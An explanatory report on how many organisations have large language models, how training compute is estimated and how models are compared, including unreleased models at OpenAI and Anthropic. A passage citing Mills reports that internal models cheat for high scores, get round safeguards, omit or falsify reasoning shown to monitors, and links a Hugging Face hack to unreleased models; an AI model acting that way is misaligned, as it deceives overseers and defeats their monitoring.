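# Counting the organisations that have large language models, and comparing models between companies

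## What outsiders can see of a company's language models

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions and do tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Here, a developer is an organisation that trained a model itself, not a firm that rents, adjusts or resells somebody else's.

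Outsiders cannot tell exactly how many organisations have large language models or whose are stronger, because developers largely decide for themselves what to show. A company can publish a model, sell access to it, use it privately or never mention it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI laboratories.

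### How a model comes to exist

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer cuts a huge collection of text, including computer code, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) to make that token more probable. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because the better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it.

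Developers track pretraining with loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing at random among four tokens.

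Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and is awkward to use for much else. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and, increasingly, by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so a published loss figure describes only the base model and leaves out whatever later training added.

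That addition may be large. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of model capability rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The timing suggests that these developments caused the faster rise, but doesn't prove it. A developer can also put one base model through several kinds of further training and sell the results under different names, which is one reason the number of model names is a poor measure of other quantities, such as the number of base models.

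### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For an ordinary language model a simple rule gives a good estimate of the pretraining part:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: about two as the token passes through the network, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion weights, on about 3.5 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists the same figure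 and puts it at roughly a fifth of the compute behind OpenAI's GPT-4. Regulators use round numbers on this scale, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, as thresholds above which legal duties apply to a model. Falcon-180B would have needed about 26 times as much compute to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The rule multiplies by the number of weights only once, so it undercounts the work done by a "looped" transformer, a newer design that passes each token through the same weights more than once. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Inkling 2 Mini, a model from the company Thinking Machines, as looped.

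More often, outsiders lack the inputs for an estimate. Rahman and colleagues could confirm 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, a scale that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 prices. Another 86 might have passed it, but their developers had not published enough to tell. Outside estimates can also be wrong for closely watched companies. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less.

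### One question and its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of hard science questions with four options each. The following question is invented, and easier than the real ones, but it has the same form:

> A hydrogen line with a laboratory wavelength of 656.3 nanometres appears at 662.9 nanometres in the spectrum of a galaxy. About how fast is the galaxy receding? (A) 30 km/s (B) 300 km/s (C) 3,000 km/s (D) 30,000 km/s

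The wavelength has grown by about 1%, so the galaxy recedes at about 1% of the speed of light, and the answer is C. When Epoch AI runs this benchmark, the model may reason at any length but must give its choice in the form "Answer: C". A program then compares the letter with the key. A match earns one point, and any other response earns none, even if it gives the correct speed in the wrong format. The score is the percentage of questions that earn the point, averaged over repeated runs, sixteen for most models.

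Such a percentage reflects lucky guesses and formatting errors as well as the questions a model can work out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and guesses at the rest. Guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 60 + 40/4, or 70%. If a random tenth of the model's answers are in the wrong format, the expected score drops to 63%. Bad formatting can even push a score below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Yi-34B-Chat, an early Chinese model, averaged 15%.

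Other benchmarks set tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program or filling in forms on a computer. For these the tester needs a scaffold, software that gives the model instructions and tools and feeds the result of each step back to it. The model's test-time compute, the computing it uses while answering, then becomes part of the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task in simulation, and that its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are first-party scores, which a developer reports for its own models. Anyone else needs access to the model to produce a third-party score.

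### The states a model can be in

How much access outsiders have depends on what the developer has done with the model since training began.

| State | Existence | Size | Training compute | Scores | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Known only through announcements or leaks | Hidden | Hidden; rough guesses at best | None to check | Hidden |
| Finished, internal use only | Known only through announcements, leaks or published results | Hidden | Rarely disclosed | Whatever the developer publishes | Visible only in work the developer shows |
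| Open to selected testers or customers | Usually announced | Usually hidden | Rarely disclosed | Developer's, plus any that testers may publish | Visible to those testers |
| Sold through an interface | Public | Usually hidden | Usually an outside estimate | Anyone can measure them | Anyone can observe it, within the safeguards |
| Open-weight | Public | Exact | Disclosed, or a fair estimate | Anyone can measure them | Anyone can observe and alter it |

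Outsiders can see almost nothing of a model in training. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic moved pretraining of its next frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, to January. That report gives outsiders a date but no model to test. After training ends, a company may use the model for its own research for months while independent testers still have no access. Epoch AI leaves such models out of the benchmarks it runs itself, and gives Google's older PaLM and Gopher as examples.

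Developers sometimes release a single measurement. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models and put an unreleased one on the same chart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI took the measurements on text from its own codebase, so outsiders, who do not have that text, cannot repeat the test. Pachocki writes that publishing took some thought because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

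Selected testers see more, but they may not be free to share what they see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have little means of checking those conclusions.

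A company can also offer the same model both publicly and by application. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Somebody counting product names would count this model twice. Testing Fable would reveal a good deal about Mythos, except in the areas that the safeguards block.

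Most people use the strongest models through an interface sold by the developer. The customer sends text to the developer's computers, receives text back and pays by the token. That makes independent testing cheap. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. A test of 200 questions, with 300 tokens in each question and 5,000 in each answer, would cost about $40 a run, or about $650 for sixteen runs.

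The weights stay with the developer, however, and the customer cannot always tell which model produced a reply. When an earlier version, Fable 5, came out in June, Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that queries on some sensitive topics would go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered these safeguards on average, but a benchmark full of cybersecurity questions could trigger them far more often. An interface also does not reveal who trained the model behind it. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues could not establish whether EinsteinGPT, a product of the software company Salesforce, ran on Salesforce's own model or one from OpenAI.

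Anyone can download an open-weight model, count its weights and run it on their own machines. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI placed the open-weight model GLM 5.3 in an offline test environment, where it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The company may still keep the training data secret, and an outsider who doesn't know the number of training tokens has only one of the two numbers the compute rule requires.

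### Who needs the answers

Regulators need a count of developers and a figure for compute because many of their rules start from one or the other. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China had largely assumed that more capable models would come from bigger pretraining runs. He saw signs that the gains from pretraining were running out. That now looks wrong, because Cotra and colleagues find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. His concern about compute thresholds has held up better, though for a different reason. If frontier Claude models take less than 10^26 FLOP, a rule that begins at 10^26 does not cover them.

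American legislators are considering three bills that would set up a new regulator to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Governments that want to know who is ahead in a national race care about the best model a rival has, released or not. A buyer can ignore unreleased models, and may not learn much from a general ranking either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two ranked highest, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Safety researchers also have to consider models that are only used internally, since a model can do harm inside the company that built it.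 An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Who leads in December 2026

Among public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart and colleagues give Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which was a record when the model came out on November 9, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, which keeps its own index, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its release. Google was close behind in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its Gemini 4 Argon at 166. They also found that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from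 six or seven months earlier.

Among public models, one model rarely leads for long. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Sources at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's own charts include an internal model from November that scores well above Fable 5.2.

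## Who holds large models without publishing them

An unpublished model is one that its developer has trained and kept, and that the public cannot download or use. Leading AI companies have such models, and so do some firms that train models for use in their own business. Well-funded start-ups and governments may have them too. The evidence ranges from mathematical proofs that anyone can check to remarks on a podcast.

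News reports often confuse having a model with being able to train one or having access to one. For a count of developers, an organisation has a model if it trained the weights and still holds them. It is able to train one if it has the chips, staff, data and money, whether or not it has begun. It has access if it can use a model that somebody else trained. A funding round or an order for chips is evidence of ability to train, and a contract with OpenAI is evidence of access. On the day Discovery Loop was founded, the forecasting company FutureSearch listed it among six start-ups that each had billions of dollars to spend. Discovery Loop could presumably pay for a training run, but it had had almost no time to complete one.

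### Leading companies with unreleased models

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, because the models have become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the company and offer outsiders only products built with them.

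The worry comes partly from reinforcement learning. As models become more capable, they get better at earning high scores by cheating, sometimes by getting round safeguards. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes leave this reasoning out, or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

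OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned delays to pretraining for a recent model. Neither company disputed in its reply that stronger internal models exist.

The report is weaker evidence on other points. Its sources are anonymous, and employees worried about safety are probably more willing than their colleagues to discuss it with a reporter, so readers can't infer a percentage from "many employees". The report also gives no figure for "far more powerful".

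Anthropic and OpenAI have both published mathematics from models that outsiders cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Mowshowitz (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made headway on roughly 9% of them.

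Proofs are unusually good evidence because mathematicians can check them without access to the model. They can't check a company's own benchmark scores this way. Even when a proof is correct, readers still depend on the company to tell them which model found it, how many attempts it made and how much help it had.

Accidents can expose a model too. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to unreleased models.

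A leading company may hold a model back for safety, or sometimes because a government asks it to. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", which left time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Earlier in the year, the government had told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the models' cybersecurity abilities.

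In other cases the model isn't finished. Epoch AI's list of very large models, drawn up around mid-2025, included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Epoch AI put the model's compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

An outsider can therefore be nearly certain that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models, but much less certain how many they have or how good they are. This uncertainty has little effect on a count of developers, because every list already includes both companies, but it makes ranking them much harder.

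### Start-ups that have released little or nothing

Since the release of ChatGPT, well-known researchers have left the large laboratories to found heavily funded start-ups, which investors call neolabs. Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies, counts more than 40 that together raised $40 billion over three years. Not all of them train language models, and several have not shown any work publicly.

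Lists of companies with no published model go out of date quickly. In 2026 a table in GeekWire's *The virgin unicorns* listed "None" as the product of both Reflection AI, which had raised $2.1 billion, and Ineffable Intelligence, which had raised $1.1 billion. Reflection had spent its first year in stealth, building software agents that write code. FutureSearch reports that by November the company had published a technical report on a model called Beam and opened a security-testing tool to approved partners. The same table listed only one product for Thinking Machines, Tinker, and the company has since released its Inkling models. Using such a table to count companies without a model therefore requires checking every row against the current month's news.

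Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the hardest case. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders promised to release only one product, a safe superintelligence, and nothing before it. SSI has about 50 employees and has raised about $8 billion. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI had released no model, product or paper by November 25, 2026.

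The best evidence of what SSI has is a July 2026 joint announcement with NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train large models (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA had invested in SSI and would give it access to NVIDIA's next generation of hardware, increasing SSI's compute about tenfold. NVIDIA said it had first obtained "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

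That wording suggests SSI had promising results at a modest scale in July but had not yet tested them at a large one. SSI almost certainly has models of some sort, because this kind of research requires training them. It is unclear whether any of them is a large language model, because the announcement refers to "a new research direction" without describing it.

Most other information about SSI is less reliable. In July the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model in August. On August 26 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) quoted an expert on how the model would adapt to each user and how it might compare with the most powerful systems. SSI had not announced such a model, and no launch followed.

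FutureSearch found that vendors' profiles disagree even on the company's total funding, giving it as $3 billion, $6 billion, $7 billion and $14.1 billion. None of these matches the reported rounds, which add up to $8 billion: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from NVIDIA in July 2026. The $3 billion figure matches the first two rounds alone, so it may be out of date. NVIDIA called its investment "substantial" in its announcement without giving a sum, so the $5 billion figure comes from other reports.

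FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. It also expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around June 2030 without showing anything along the way. Both forecasts are one forecaster's judgment, based mainly on more than two years of silence from a company it finds hard to read. FutureSearch does at least separate whether SSI has a model from whether it has shown one. That distinction matters because a company that never meant to sell early versions would be equally quiet whether or not it had a strong model.

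Other secretive or slow-moving start-ups are not building language models. Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, to pursue a different approach. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes this approach as "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. AMI trains them mainly on visual material, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that the company had raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old.

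A count of large language models should leave out AMI's systems unless AMI also trains a language model on text. AMI has promised to publish its findings and much of its code, although VKTR notes that the promise is untested. World Labs, another company in this field, released its Atlas system to developers in November, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*.

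### Firms that train for their own use

A company outside the AI industry may train a model on its own records for its own staff. It has little reason to publish the model. Customers don't buy it, and the weights may contain traces of confidential documents. Publishing it would also let competitors benefit from data that the company spent decades collecting.

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is the largest documented example. Epoch AI estimates that its Metabrain model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it among 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP as of about mid-2025. Epoch AI based the estimate on the number of weights and the size of the dataset, and labels it "low-precision". If the dataset figure were too high by a tenth, the true compute would be almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

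Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, also trained a large model and published a paper about it without releasing the weights. *BloombergGPT* (Wu et al., 2023) describes a model with 50 billion weights, trained on 569 billion tokens, many of them from the company's own financial archive. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token gives a training compute of 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (5.69 × 10^11), or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one sixty-fifth of the estimate for Aramco.

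Outsiders know about these models because the owners chose to talk about them. Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading laboratories, high scores on public benchmarks and the most popular large models on Hugging Face, so it could easily have missed a firm that stayed quiet. An internal model has no public release, no downloads and usually no place on a leaderboard. Without an announcement, those searches would probably have missed Metabrain.

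A count can also be too high if it accepts too many announcements. A bank or telephone company that advertises "our own AI model" may have trained one from scratch, adapted an open-weight model on its own documents, or put its name on a service from OpenAI. Only training from scratch makes it a developer. Useful evidence of that would be a stated number of weights and training tokens, a description of the hardware, or a technical paper by employees who did the pretraining. A product name alone is weak evidence, as the confusion over Salesforce's EinsteinGPT showed.

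Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, disclosed enough about its Pangu Ultra model for Epoch AI to calculate its training compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, from the number of weights and the size of the dataset. Huawei's researchers also compared their use of compute with that of other models.

### Governments and armed forces

Government models are the hardest to count because governments have reason to keep them secret. But many apparent government models belong to someone else. An intelligence agency can run a commercial model on a closed network, which has no connection to the public internet. The public cannot use that copy and may never hear of it. The agency can use the model, and may physically hold the weights, but did not train it. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, which the company announced in June 2025 for American national security agencies, are an example. Counting each agency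 as a developer would count Anthropic several times.

Armed forces can also adapt an open-weight model without telling its developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT by further training one of Meta's early Llama models. The tool's existence is not evidence that the military can pretrain a large model, even if the tool is secret and useful.

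Some governments pay for training directly, but they don't always intend to keep the model private. Falcon-180B came from an Abu Dhabi government institute that published the weights. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a plan, supported by Japan's economy ministry, for a cluster in Japan with 27,500 of NVIDIA's newest processors. NVIDIA's partner in the project is a company called Noetra, and they aim to produce open models. The plan would give Japan the capacity to train large models, but the announcement is not evidence that its government has one.

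A classified model that a state trained from scratch would leave fewer traces than any of these. The state doesn't need to attract investors or customers, and it can forbid its staff to talk and hide the cost inside a larger budget. Outsiders can be fairly confident that many agencies have access to large models and that several states can train them, but they have very little evidence for or against the existence of secret models that states have trained themselves.

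### Sorting the cases

A person counting organisations with unpublished language models might sort some of these cases as follows.

| Organisation | Has an unpublished language model? | Able to train one? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Aramco | Yes, by its own account | Yes |
| Bloomberg | Yes, as of 2023 | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Probably, given its money and hardware |
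| Ineffable Intelligence | Unknown | It has the money |
| AMI Labs | Probably not; it builds world models | It has the money |
| Noetra | No sign of one | Once the cluster is running |
| Agencies using Claude Gov | Not on this evidence; the model is Anthropic's | Varies |

Of the nine rows, four have good evidence of an unpublished language model and two more are possible, so a defensible count is four to six. These add only two to four organisations to the total number of developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already counted for their public models. The additions are Aramco and Bloomberg, and possibly SSI and Ineffable Intelligence.

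### Could a frontier developer stay secret?

Many people who follow the industry would say that these uncertainties apply only to models well below the frontier. Training a model that competes with the best requires many advanced chips, a large supply of electricity, researchers with rare experience and a lot of money. Few companies sell the chips. Most of the researchers have worked at a handful of laboratories, where colleagues notice when they leave. Investors and suppliers like to announce their deals. On this view, a developer might hide one of these things, but not all of them for the years it would take to catch up.

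The record of the neolabs supports this. SSI is extremely secretive for a private company, yet outsiders know its founders, approximate headcount, main investors and whose chips it will use. Thinking Machines' hardware plans also became public when NVIDIA announced that the two companies would deploy at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA systems. The leading labs' funding is also hard to match. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported that Anthropic had just secured another $15 billion from Microsoft and NVIDIA, nearly twice what SSI has raised in total.

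Large organisations also leak. More than two dozen people spoke to one reporter about what OpenAI and Anthropic have not released, even though these are two of the most valuable secrets in the industry.

Still, the argument applies mainly to frontier models. Aramco's model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fortieth of the 4.6 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, which xAI had released by the time of the list. A project of Aramco's size needs far fewer resources, so the case that it would be impossible to hide is weaker. The argument hardly applies to a model of BloombergGPT's size, because a firm could rent the computers for a few months and only the cloud company would need to know.

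Identifying developers by their known hardware is also an incomplete method. Epoch AI began with seven developers that it knew had enough chips for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. The models on its final list came from twelve developers, six of which were not among those seven: Anthropic, Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu. None of the six was hiding, and Epoch AI found them by other means.

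Money may be less of an obstacle than it appears from the headline sums. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, the average neolab on Radical Ventures' count, with up to $1 billion, could pay for about thirty such runs. This overstates the neolabs' position, because a training bill leaves out salaries and probably earlier experiments, and a model as good as the best of 2024 is now far from the frontier. Even so, some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan, so outsiders had been looking for larger projects than the frontier required.

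The argument does not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or SSI, because their existence is well known. But outsiders don't know what unpublished models they have, and a well-known company can keep a model secret for months. The most likely surprise at the frontier is therefore a strong model from a company already on the list. SSI is an obvious candidate, although nothing it has shown so far suggests that it is close to having one.

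An industrial firm is much less likely to have an unpublished frontier model. It could train a useful model in private, but to compete at the frontier it would have to hire scarce researchers and buy enough hardware that its shareholders would ask about it, for a product it did not intend to sell.

A government is the most plausible exception. It can classify the budget and staff, and it may value the model because rivals don't know about it. But it would still need to obtain the chips, and most people with recent experience building frontier models work for companies. Getting a finished model from one of those companies, by contract or theft, would usually be quicker than training one in secret, and would not increase the number of developers.

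## Choosing what to count and listing the known developers

The number of known developers depends on the definition as much as on the search, so a total is unclear unless its unit is stated. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models from 12 organisations. Grouped by product name, such as Claude or Gemini, the models make up 15 families.

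### What to count as one

Organisations are the natural unit for counting who has a large language model, but joint projects and mergers complicate the count. Rahman and colleagues credited a model made by several organisations to each of them, so the organisations' totals add up to more than the 81 models in the dataset. They also listed DeepMind separately from Google for models released before DeepMind merged with Google's AI division in 2023. That suits a history of the field, but it would list one company as two among today's developers.

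Models are harder to count, because developers keep changing a model after pretraining. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast of model numbers, counts each new training run as one model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, so the two count as one under this rule. But Epoch AI's website has separate pages for five dated versions of GPT-4o, which would also count as one model under that rule.

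The list of 33 models falls in between. Epoch AI left out the many variants of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B but listed OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o or another model on the list, the training-run rule would remove both o1 and o3, leaving 31 models from the same number of organisations.

### What a developer must have done

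Companies that only rent a model are easy to rule out. Rahman and colleagues give the examples of the chat service YouChat and the writing service Rytr, which both run on OpenAI's models.

Fine-tuning is less clear-cut, because a company can do a great deal of further training on an existing model. *Thomson* (2026) describes Thomson-1.0-Large, whose makers used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. That is nearly twice the total that Bloomberg reported for training BloombergGPT from scratch. A database that included every model above 10^23 FLOP, regardless of its starting point, would list both. A rule that counted only models trained from scratch would make Bloomberg a developer but not Thomson's makers, at least on the basis of this model. That result looks odd as a measure of effort, but it makes more sense if the aim is to find out who could produce a base model without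 anyone else's weights.

As a compromise, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes a model as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The developer of Thomson-1.0-Large would count as a provider if training the base model took less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Applying the rule requires knowing the base model's training compute, which many developers keep secret.

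In distillation, a company trains one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek used R1's answers to improve smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B therefore contains work by both Meta and DeepSeek, but it adds no new developer to the list because both already qualify through other models. A company that pretrains its own model and then trains it on a rival's answers also counts as a developer, since the weights are its own, although some of the model's skill came from the rival's model.

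### How large, how good or how expensive

Small changes in a compute threshold can remove whole companies. Applying higher thresholds to Epoch AI's published estimates gives the following counts.

| Minimum training compute | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 16 | 8 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 | 5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the minimum removes Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and NVIDIA. At 10^26 FLOP, only xAI (Grok-3) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) are left. The lower three rows omit eight OpenAI and Google models for which Epoch AI gives no figure, so either company might belong in the last row too. Anthropic's place there is also doubtful, because Epoch AI calls its estimate for Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

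Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 FLOP. Since June, the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on Sam McCandlish's remarks. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more models from Anthropic than from most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

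A threshold based on capability doesn't exclude models for being trained efficiently. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts the compute for DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and reports that it scored higher than every other open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's quality measure. Llama 3.1-405B took more than ten times as much compute. A compute threshold set between the two would include the Llama model and exclude DeepSeek's, while a threshold based on scores could do the reverse. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose the test, and that small models can now easily reach a score that only the best models reached in 2023.

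Cost is a third possibility. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the documentation for its database, lists several ways a model can qualify as "notable". One is to have cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If a company spent $500 million on one model, the minimum for later ones would rise to $5 million. Rules like these can halve a count. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable.

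The definition of "frontier" needs checking too. In July 2026 Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it came out. By October it had changed the cutoff to the top five, so counts of frontier models from those two months would differ even if nobody had released anything in between.

### How Epoch AI looked for large models

To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI started with the companies known to have enough chips and went through all their recent releases. It checked other organisations in its database more briefly.

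Epoch AI used leaderboards to find developers it might not have thought of. It looked at widely used tests such as MMLU, MATH and GPQA, and at Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of three models that Epoch AI already believed were above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. On two Chinese leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, it used a slightly lower cutoff and examined every model that scored above models known to be just under the threshold, such as Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B.

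The third source was Hugging Face, where Epoch AI checked the most downloaded large models. This only finds popular open-weight models.

Epoch AI treated models with high scores or many downloads as candidates, then estimated their training compute. The search could miss a model that used a lot of compute but performed badly, unless Epoch AI was already watching its developer.

### Estimating the compute

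Occasionally the developer publishes the number of operations used in training, as Inflection did for Inflection-2. Otherwise, Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the preferred method is to calculate it from the number of weights and training tokens, counting six operations per weight per token.

Many recent models need an adjustment. In a mixture-of-experts model, the network contains many groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The rule should then use the active weights, the ones that do work on a given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights in total, 49 billion of them active, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens:

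6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times too high. That would wrongly place V4-Pro, which is just under 10^25 FLOP, among the largest known training runs.

If the weights or tokens are secret but the hardware is known, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

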